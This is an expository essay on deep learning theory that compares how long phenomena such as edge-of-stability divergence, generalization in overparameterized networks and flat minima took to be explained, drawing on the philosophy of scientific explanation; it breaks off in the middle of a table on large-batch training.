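# How quickly puzzling deep learning phenomena have been explained after their discovery

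## How networks are trained, and when a puzzle about them counts as explained

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers until the function reproduces a set of examples. Image recognition, translation software and chatbots all use deep learning. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and trained networks have often behaved in ways that the theory of the day did not predict. For example, networks big enough to memorize their training examples also did well on new ones. In some small experiments, a network memorized its examples early, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then began to get them right with no change to the set-up. Researchers explained some of these surprises within a year or two, but others have gone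 unexplained for decades.

This lack of understanding is unusual because the underlying equations are known. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that experimenters know the training rule exactly and can record every internal quantity at every step. The difficulty is that a huge number of simple operations interact. Simon and colleagues also describe how theorists' questions have changed. Theorists first asked which functions a simple model can represent, and later asked when learning from a finite sample carries over to new data. Large networks then did better than the resulting guarantees could explain, which left theorists, like natural scientists, with observed regularities they had yet to explain. Here, a phenomenon is a repeatable behaviour of trained networks that the theory of the time did not predict.

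### How a network learns

A network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers and then applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces the network's output, for example a probability for each possible label. The numbers in the tables are called parameters, or weights, and training means finding good values for them.

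The loss measures how bad the current values are. It is a single number, such as the average squared difference between the network's answers and the correct ones over the training examples. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At every step the computer moves all the parameters a little way against the slope:

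new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate (or step size) is a small positive number that the engineer picks, and papers usually write it η.

Full-batch training computes the gradient over the entire training set at every step, which is slow when the set is large. In practice, each step uses a mini-batch, a random selection of perhaps a few hundred examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent because each step follows a noisy estimate of the full-batch gradient. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every parameter by a small fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep restoring its size.

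Engineers lower the loss on the training examples in order to get good generalization, which is performance on data not used in training. To measure it, they hold back a separate test set and compare the training error, which is the network's error on the training examples, with the test error, which is its error on the test set. A network is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, and interpolation means that it does fit every training example exactly. Statistics textbooks gave a reason to avoid both. A curve with as many free coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, including measurement errors, and swing wildly between them.

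Several of the puzzles concern the shape of the loss, pictured as a landscape over all possible parameter values. The gradient gives the slope of this landscape at a point, and the Hessian gives its curvature there. The Hessian is a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the loss curves independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the word in this sense and warn that other authors have used it for various other quantities.

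Most large language models are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Their characteristic component is attention, in which each position in the text takes in an average of the information at other positions, weighted by their computed relevance to it.

### Four stages and two starting dates

Researchers use "explained" for anything from a plausible paragraph in a discussion section to a formula that matches measurements to the second decimal place. To compare how long explanations took, we therefore need to date specific achievements, and four are suitable.

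1. A candidate explanation is a proposed mechanism with suggestive evidence.
2. A model explanation is a simplified system, solved or fully analysed, that shows the phenomenon and makes plain why it occurs there.
3. A tested explanation predicts numbers in realistic networks, or predicts which changes switch the phenomenon on and off.
4. A settled explanation is a tested explanation that specialists accept and that they have reconciled with its rivals.

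Researchers do not always reach the stages in this order. An experimenter may find the switch for a phenomenon before any theorist has solved a simplified system that shows it. Stage 3 emphasizes predicting new results because a theorist who derives an already known result, which is called retrodiction, can adjust the assumptions until the right answer comes out.

The lag is the time from a starting date to one of these stages. The starting date can reasonably be either the first report or recognition. The first report is the earliest publication that clearly shows the phenomenon, whether or not anyone noticed. Recognition is the date of the publication after which the field treated the phenomenon as a puzzle, often the publication that named it.

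The choice between them can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In a hypothetical case, an engineer publishes a paper on speech recognition in 2008 in which one plot shows a strange dip in the test error, and nobody remarks on it. In 2018 another group finds the same dip in image classifiers, names it and suggests a cause, and dozens of papers follow. In 2020 theorists solve a small model of it. In 2023 somebody correctly predicts which change to the training procedure will remove the dip from a full-sized network. Late in 2026 specialists still disagree about two rival explanations.

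| Stage | Year reached | Lag from first report (2008) | Lag from recognition (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 2018 | 10 years | 0 years |
| Model | 2020 | 12 years | 2 years |
| Tested | 2023 | 15 years | 5 years |
| Settled | not yet | at least 18 years | at least 8 years |

The lag in this history could be given as fifteen years, counting from the first report of the puzzle, or as five, counting from when it was widely recognized. The longer figure measures how long the phenomenon went unexplained, including a decade in which nobody was working on it. The shorter figure is closer to how long the research took. Both measures are biased. Once a phenomenon is famous, people search old journals for earlier reports, and each one they find lengthens the lag from first report. Researchers also tend to name a phenomenon when they have something to propose about it, which can make the lag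 from recognition misleadingly short.

The last row of the table is a censored case, a phenomenon that still has no explanation of the required kind, so we know only that its lag is longer than the time since its discovery. Any statistics on lags have to include such cases, because leaving them out would remove the hardest puzzles and make the field look quicker than it is.

### What philosophers require of an explanation

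The four stages are a practical device, but each has some support in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern debate to Carl Hempel, who held that we explain something by deriving it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the conclusion must not follow without that law. On this account, we can explain where Mars will be next year by deriving its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity.

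In deep learning, the update rule can serve as the law in Hempel's account, because it is programmed in and so holds without exception. A model explanation derives a behaviour from this rule in a system simple enough to solve, so Hempel's account requires stage 2. But Hempel also requires true premises, and the assumptions of a simplified system are false of a real network. A strict follower of Hempel would therefore accept the derivation as an explanation of the simplified system only.

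Two well-known counterexamples show that deriving a fact is also not enough to explain it. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the same angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. In the second example, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so becomes pregnant, so Jones will not become pregnant. This argument is sound, but it does not explain why he won't.

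According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), James Woodward requires an explanation to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Jones would still not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking the pills, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. A good explanation of the electric field around a straight charged wire also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop, and it leaves out the wire's colour, which makes no difference. Woodward's requirement is stage 3, in the version that requires an account to predict what switches a phenomenon on and off. Woodward also considers how wide a range of interventions a relation survives. Hooke's law for a spring fails once someone stretches the spring too far, while Newton's law of gravitation survives a much wider range. Tested explanations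 in deep learning vary in the same way, from those that hold for one architecture on one dataset to those that hold for nearly everything anyone has tried.

Carl Craver and other philosophers of biology look for mechanisms, meaning parts whose organized activity produces the behaviour. Craver calls the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens them. Many candidate explanations of network behaviour are sketches in this sense. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, reports a stricter requirement from the same school, that a model's variables correspond to identifiable components of the real system and its causal relations to what those components do. Only stage 3 could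 meet this requirement, and only if the test involves finding the parts inside an actual network.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how researchers find the mechanisms in a network. They break the network's task into operations, locate the components that carry them out, and reassemble the pieces into a working model. Rabiza's example is OpenAI's work on neurons that respond to curves in an image-recognition network. The team traced the weights that feed those neurons back to the input, inferred an algorithm, and set out to build it from scratch in a new network.

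Philip Kitcher argues that science explains by unifying, that is, by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. Newton did this when he brought falling bodies and planets under one theory. Stage 4 comes closest to this, because specialists who reconcile rival accounts usually show that they are parts or special cases of a single account. But Kitcher's standard is stricter, since specialists can settle on an explanation of one phenomenon that doesn't help explain any other.

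Philosophers have no universally agreed theory of scientific explanation, as Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. This is one reason to date several stages of explanation rather than a single moment.

### A case that passes every stage

One result about gradient descent is simple enough to check against the whole standard. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is (a/2)x², a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature a. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with x − ηax, which is (1 − ηa)x. After t steps, the starting value has been multiplied by (1 − ηa)^t. If 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks to zero and training succeeds. If η exceeds 2/a, 1 − ηa falls below −1, and x flips from one side of the minimum to the other, moving farther out each time.

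With a = 10 the threshold is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.19 the factor is −0.9, so a parameter that starts at 1 goes to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729, and after 50 steps it is about 0.005 from the minimum. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, so from the same start the parameter goes to −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.331. After 50 steps it is about 117 from the minimum, and the loss has grown from 5 to roughly 69,000. Raising the learning rate by about 10% made training diverge instead of converge, which would look mysterious to anyone who saw only the two loss curves.

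With many parameters, the argument applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines the threshold learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the threshold is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11, it still converges in the direction with curvature 1 but diverges in the other, so the run as a whole diverges. For any quadratic loss with positive curvatures, gradient descent is therefore stable as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η.

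The candidate explanation is that each step is so long that it overshoots the minimum and lands farther up the opposite slope than it began. The alternating signs are the suggestive evidence. The model explanation is the algebra above, which solves the system completely. A tested explanation also has to identify changes that start or stop the divergence, and there are several here. Lowering the curvature from 10 to 9 at the rate of 0.21 changes the factor to −0.89 and restores convergence. Moving the starting point doesn't affect whether the run diverges, unless it starts exactly at the minimum. Cohen and colleagues prove that momentum, a common variant that adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises the largest stable curvature to (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.21, that limit is about 18, so adding momentum should make the diverging run converge,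 and it does.

The threshold also predicts the sharpness at which a real network becomes unstable. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier at a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. The sharpness rose during training, and when it crossed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as on the parabola, until the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

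Researchers accept the threshold even when they study networks that exceed it without diverging. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) states that traditional convergence proofs assume a learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, because a standard result, the Descent Lemma, then guarantees that the loss falls at every step. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) states that gradient descent on a quadratic loss either converges or diverges exponentially, except at exactly the threshold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) starts from the same formula. None of these papers offers a rival account of the quadratic case, so the explanation is settled, at stage 4.

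This case is easy because the derivation takes only two lines, and the lag between discovery and explanation is negligible. It shows what a complete explanation looks like, but few puzzles about real networks have been explained nearly as completely.

### Narrow and broad explanations

An explanation can meet a high standard and still be worth little. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this criticism of much of the research on puzzling phenomena. It focuses on "edge cases", behaviours that conflict with researchers' intuitions but rarely occur when engineers build real systems, and examines three of them. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. In grokking, a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has memorized its training data. The lottery ticket hypothesis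 holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that would do as well as the full network if trained alone. By June 2025 the three founding papers had more than 7,000 citations combined, and 149 of the main papers at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's largest conferences, mentioned at least one of the three phenomena by name.

Their evidence that these phenomena have little practical relevance is fairly strong. Double descent is not expected when engineers apply suitable regularization, such as weight decay, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Grokking mostly requires small artificial datasets or deliberately enlarged starting weights. The original method for finding a lottery ticket starts by training the large network, so it loses the saving in computation that made the idea attractive. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the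 lottery ticket hypothesis, has said that people should no longer work on it as a research area, though he thinks the original paper still has lessons for how to do science.

Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, made to fit one phenomenon after the fact, from broad theories about how deep learning works in general. They parody the narrow kind with a "unified theory" of double descent and grokking, which rounds all the parameters of a network and counts the prime numbers among them. The count closely follows test performance in one example of each phenomenon. They think it is better to use a phenomenon to revise a general belief, as double descent made researchers reconsider the old rule that a model only gets worse as it grows past its best size.

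The parody reaches stage 1 at most, and only if its correlation is read generously. No one expects that changing the number of primes in a network would change its test error, so the parody fails Woodward's requirement, as the explanation based on the pills did. Jeffares and van der Schaar call methods built on the idea a dead end. Ruling out the parody does not answer their real complaint, which also covers true explanations. Two accounts can be equally accurate while only one helps anybody improve a network, and stages 1 to 4 do not measure that difference.

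There is still a good case for studying isolated puzzles. Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent, even though engineers almost never use it, and found a simple rule about sharpness that holds across many architectures and tasks. Earlier researchers had conjectured this rule but could not confirm it, because they worked with mini-batches and the noise obscured the pattern. Simon and colleagues, who include usefulness among their seven aims for a theory of training, compare solvable toy networks to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator, which physicists valued for what they taught about other systems.

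Jeffares and van der Schaar concede a good deal of this. They accept that small phenomena take few resources to study, are open to newcomers, and are simple enough to study with both mathematics and experiments. They also credit work on grokking with exposing a numerical flaw in softmax, a standard component of networks. They are least convincing when they answer the objection that nobody can tell in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than chance, and that funding bodies choose projects on that basis. But this shows only that funders believe they can forecast usefulness, and the paper has no data on whether they succeed.

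This dispute affects how to interpret the lag between a phenomenon's discovery and its explanation. A phenomenon that occurs in a small, artificial setting is easier to explain than one that appears only in large networks, so a field that concentrates on edge cases will accumulate short lags. Those lags would be real, but they would be weak evidence of how fast researchers come to understand the networks that people use.

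### Specialists and toy models

Stage 4 depends on what specialists accept, which is never formally decided. Räz uses consensus in the scientific community to judge whether an explanation can be grasped, but adds that the community may disagree and may be wrong. A feeling of insight is not a reliable guide either. Craver, whom Thompson quotes, writes that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". In practice the evidence for acceptance is indirect, such as when textbooks and surveys present an account without arguing for it, or when proponents of a rival account begin to build on it. Two careful readers could date acceptance several years apart, or disagree about whether a mathematician who proves theorems about small networks and an engineer who trains large ones belong to the same group of specialists. Stage 3 is easier to date because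 it depends on a specific experiment. But the standard for a realistic network also changes, and a network that seemed full-sized in 2015 is now considered a toy.

The other open judgement is whether an explanation of a toy model also applies to real networks. Theorists have proved that, for certain linear networks with one hidden layer, training does not get stuck in poor solutions. Räz calls this result a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it shows one way the behaviour could arise but leaves open whether deep nonlinear networks succeed for the same reason. By contrast, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, as Thompson summarizes them, hold that removing detail can be what makes a model explanatory, because it reveals why systems with different parts behave alike, as magnets and fluids do near their critical points. But physicists have a calculation showing that the details don't matter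 in that case, and solving a toy network does not provide one for the real network.

Even the analysis of the parabola applies only partly to neural networks. In the classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained, the swings began at the point given by the formula. On a quadratic loss they would then have grown without limit, but in the network they stayed bounded. After the spike, the loss kept falling unevenly for the rest of the run.

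## Why overparameterized networks generalize: a question open since the 1990s

Theorists have spent more than thirty years trying to explain why a network with more parameters than training examples still does well on new data. In an essay for the collection *The Mathematics of Generalization*, the statistician Leo Breiman (1995) listed unsolved problems about neural networks, including why heavily parameterized networks don't overfit. A network overfits when it learns the accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones as a result.

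Two other researchers, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, made a bet on the matter in the same year. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing a network's gradient), gives the terms in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, though he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

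Hinton concludes that both men were wrong. He thinks networks were held back because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, not because a theory was missing. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation in favour of support vector machines, which were easier to use and had a better theory. This probably left far fewer people interested in Breiman's question, so neglect explains some of the long delay in answering it.

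### The classical bound

Vapnik knew the difficulty well, because he and Alexey Chervonenkis had proved the theorem behind the standard guarantees. If someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data, its error on n examples will usually be within about 1/√n of its true error, which is less than half a percentage point for 50,000 examples. This argument doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because training searches through a vast number of classifiers for one that fits the examples, and some will fit by luck.

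Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with luck by requiring the measured error to be close to the true error for every classifier in the class at once, a condition called uniform convergence. It holds whenever the class has finite capacity, and only then. The usual measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Without its constants and logarithms, the resulting bound is

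test error − training error ≤ √(capacity / number of training examples)

With 50,000 training images, a class with capacity 500 has a gap of at most about 0.1, or ten percentage points. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights. If a network with a million parameters has a capacity of a million, the bound is √20, or about 4.5, so its test error is at most 450 percentage points above its training error. This is true of every network because no error rate exceeds 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing it to ten points would take 100 million images.

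However, parameter count is not always a good measure of capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter and infinite capacity. So perhaps a network with a million parameters could have a small capacity.

In *The Sample Complexity of Pattern Classification with Neural Networks* (1998), Peter Bartlett proposed that the size of a network's weights matters more for generalization than the size of the network. He proved a bound on generalization error that depends on the summed absolute values of the weights entering each unit and is independent of the number of units. With small weights, a network's output changes only gradually as its input changes, so the network has trouble giving opposite labels to similar examples. This candidate explanation came three years after Breiman's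 question. But the bound was for sigmoid units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function, and it does not apply to the ReLU units engineers later adopted, which replace negative values with zero.

Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro took up the idea again in 2014, in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained larger and larger networks on standard image datasets and found that the test error kept falling after the networks were big enough to fit every training example. The forum essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), whose author entered the field in early 2016, describes cautious optimism among theorists, who expected to find the sense in which real networks are simple and to get useful bounds from it.

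### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) damaged that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, with a test that took little mathematics. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorizing them.

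The networks fitted them almost perfectly. Two of the designs were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others were multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The figures below are for training without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
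|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, every network scored about 10% on the test set, the same as guessing. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels but then fell quickly, and total training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, according to the forum essay.

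Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images whose pixels had been shuffled, either in the same way for every image or differently for each, and on images of random noise. The networks still fitted the training set, and they fitted the noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggested that noise images are easier to tell apart because they are less alike than photographs of the same kind of object. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with that fraction, so the networks evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

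The result largely held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, with no retuning of its settings.

A short proof in the same paper shows why memorization doesn't require an unusual network. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The proof projects the examples onto a line on which they all land at different points. Each example gets its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that example's point and stays on for all later points. The first example activates only the first unit, so one output weight sets its label. The second example activates the first two units, and the second output weight corrects for the first unit's contribution. Continuing along the line fits all n labels. For CIFAR-10,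 with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in these experiments, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

Many researchers had attributed generalization to regularization, techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks without regularization. The small Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay to 85.75% with neither. They concluded that regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

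The ImageNet figures support a weaker statement. Without any of the regularizers, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, provided most of the benefit, giving 72.95% on its own. Regularization could also prevent memorization, since AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. The paper's remark that all the models "still generalize very well" without regularizers overstates the performance of the perceptrons, which misclassify about half of the test images.

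### What the experiment refuted

The true-label and random-label runs used the same network, training procedure and number of examples, but only the true-label run generalized. An explanation that depends only on these three things cannot account for the difference. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a class can match labels chosen by coin flips. For these networks, this measure is close to its maximum because they can match almost any labels.

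Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained network could change if one training example were replaced. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had used it to bound the test error of networks trained for a small number of steps. But this measure also doesn't depend on the labels. Hardt and Recht coauthored the new paper with Zhang, so it showed the limits of their own recent result.

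One defence was that stochastic gradient descent might reach only a small, simple part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this defence fails because training could not have fit random labels if the reachable classifiers formed a simple class.

The classical theorems remain true, because they give conditions that guarantee a small gap and don't imply a large gap where those conditions fail. They must also hold for every possible source of data, including sources much less orderly than photographs. The experiment also doesn't rule out explanations that use the labels or the trained weights. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of interpolation, cautioned that it doesn't exclude bounds based on the margin, the distance between the examples and the boundary that separates the classes.

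Noisy data raise a further difficulty. If even the best possible classifier would get 10% of labels wrong, a network that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, has zero training error and at least 10% test error. The gap is at least ten points however much data there is, so no bound on the gap that shrinks to zero with more data can apply. Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that kernel machines, which are linear models on a fixed set of transformed inputs, also interpolate and still predict well, so the puzzle isn't limited to deep networks.

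### Which solution gradient descent picks

Many parameter settings fit the training data exactly but make different predictions on new data. Some researchers therefore study which of these solutions the training algorithm tends to find, a preference called its implicit bias.

In linear regression, the solution that gradient descent finds is known exactly. Suppose there is one example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, and the model predicts w₁ + 2w₂. The weights (5, 0) fit it, and so do (1, 2) and infinitely many others. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only add multiples of the input (1, 2) to the weights, so it must end at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, or distance from zero. The same holds with many examples, because every update is a linear combination of the training inputs. Gradient descent therefore finds the smallest-norm solution without an explicit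 penalty on large weights.

Zhang and colleagues gave this argument in 2016 and also showed that it explains little. They fitted a kernel machine exactly to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2% test error. When they first passed the images through a standard filter, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose from about 220 to 390, so the model with the larger norm generalized better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models use different input features, but it shows that the norm alone can't rank models.

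For classification, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues supplied the missing step in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, first circulated in 2017. They studied a linear classifier trained with logistic loss on examples that a flat boundary can separate. Because this loss never reaches zero, the weights keep growing, but their direction slowly approaches that of the boundary with the largest margin. Older theorems give a bound on the test error of large-margin classifiers that does not depend on the number of parameters. Together these results form a model explanation, because they identify the solution and explain why it should generalize. They can also account for the random-label experiment in this setting, since random labels normally force the boundary close to some examples, which shrinks the margin and weakens the guarantee.

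Deep networks are harder to analyze because their parameters multiply one another across layers, and no comparable theorem identifies the solution that training picks in a practical network. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which gradient descent finds a classifier with almost no test error, yet any uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even one restricted to the classifiers that gradient descent actually produces. Knowing the implicit bias exactly would not fix such a bound, because for each trained classifier there is another, equally typical dataset that it gets almost entirely wrong, and the bound has to cover that pairing too.

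### Bounds that are below 100%

Other theorists got informative guarantees by measuring how much information a trained network contains. Before training, they fix a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible network. If the trained network's string has B bits, then with high probability the gap is at most about √(0.35B/n). Stored at 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes about 53 million bits, and with n = 50,000 images the bound is 19, which is useless. If the same network could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the bound would be 0.26. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training leaves it compressible.

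Dziugaite and Roy obtained such a guarantee for a real network in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose parameters carry random noise. Parameters that tolerate more noise need to hold less information, an idea related to the flatness of the loss around a solution. On a two-class version of MNIST, they proved upper bounds on the error of roughly 16 to 22%, depending on the network, when the measured error was about 3%. The bound was correctly vacuous for a network trained on random labels.

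Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) by restricting training to a small random subset of directions and rounding the results. Lotfi and other coauthors extended the method to language models in 2023, and by 2024 to models with up to 70 billion parameters. These results are impressive after two decades of vacuous bounds. But the bounds give only an upper limit on the error, often well above the measured value, and they apply to the compressed network, which may perform worse than the original. They also don't explain why training produces compressible networks, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

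### Whether simplicity is the answer

Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed that part in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by studying small networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and nearly all are patternless. Networks with random parameters were far more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complicated one, by enough to offset the much greater number of complicated functions. When the researchers widened the spread of the starting weights, this bias weakened and the networks generalized worse on simple targets. An explanation needs this kind of test, in which changing the proposed cause changes the outcome, but these networks were far from realistic ones.

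Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step in these explanations, the inference from simplicity to generalization. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of models to generalization. Newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of a single trained model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this to generalization. Whether a single model is simple also depends on the language used to describe it, since a model with a long description in one language can have a short one in another. They conclude that the newer accounts rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem.

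The compression bound gives a stronger guarantee to a network with a shorter description, but it holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives its shortest strings to strange functions. Only a few networks can have short strings, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the training data by chance. The bound gives no reason to expect that a network trained on photographs will be one of these few. For that to happen, the functions the network tends to learn have to match the regularities of the photographs, which depends on the world as well as the algorithm.

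Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor of the compression bounds, nevertheless thinks the mystery is overstated. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that a model can be as flexible as we like and still generalize if it has a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. He adds that long-established bounds already describe this, and that linear models and kernel machines show the same supposedly strange behaviour. Two months later, Yaoyu Zhang took nearly the opposite view in *Mysteries of deep learning* (2025), a set of slides for students. He dates the puzzle to 1995, calls it "not well solved till now", and lists statistical learning theory among the frameworks that are ineffective for understanding deep learning.

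Wilson is right that overparameterized networks don't contradict learning theory, and his bounds show that counting parameters was the wrong way to apply it. But his argument doesn't explain a difference in the table of CIFAR-10 results. The Inception network and the three-layer perceptron are about the same size, and both fit all the training images exactly, but Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly and the perceptron 52%. Once the results are known, one can say that convolution suits photographs better. But calculating the 34-point difference from the architecture and the data would require a definite measure of which functions each network tends to learn, and theorists have no general measure of this kind.

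People who agree that classical theory failed still differ on what should replace it. A commenter on the forum essay points out that theories of extremely wide networks don't rely on capacity and can reproduce generalization on MNIST. The essayist answers that the goals of the programme Simon and colleagues describe have become too unambitious to be interesting. He wants either a clearly new insight, comparable to relativity in physics, or striking experimental results. By that standard, explaining why large networks need not overfit is modest progress, because engineers want to know how well a particular network will do before they train it.

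Breiman's 1995 question implies that the behaviour was already familiar, so the first report dates from that year at the latest. Recognition came in November 2016 with the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Bartlett offered a candidate explanation in 1998. A model explanation for linear classifiers followed in 2017, 22 years after the first report but one year after recognition. As of October 2026, no tested explanation covers realistic networks in general and none is settled, so the case is censored at 31 years from the first report, or nearly ten from recognition.

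## Flat and sharp minima: a debate since 1997

Training usually ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply when some parameters change a little. When many solutions fit the training data, their flatness might indicate which will do well on new examples. Researchers have argued for almost thirty years about whether flat minima generalize better, and if so, why.

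Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, claimed that flat minima generalize better because they take fewer bits to describe. Suppose a weight lies between −8 and 8. If the network works equally well anywhere in an interval one unit wide, the range holds 16 such intervals, and 4 bits are enough to specify one. If the interval is only 1/1,024 wide, specifying it takes 14 bits. A network with 1,000 such weights needs 4,000 bits in the first case and 14,000 in the second. By the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description is simpler and less likely to overfit. The compression bounds of the 2010s and 2020s rest on a similar idea.

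Their training algorithm lowered the error while trying to enlarge a box around the current weights within which the network's outputs barely changed. In one test, they trained networks to sort 200 noisy points into two classes, a task on which no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained by ordinary backpropagation finished 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this floor. Ten trained from the same starting weights with the search for flat minima finished at most 0.25 points above it. But the search also switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units, so the test doesn't separate the effect of flatness from that of using a smaller network.

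### Large batches

Engineers like large mini-batches because many processors can share the work, but networks trained this way often did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, attributed this to sharp minima. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They ran each setup five times, training until the loss stopped improving.

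To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. Each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and the score was

100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
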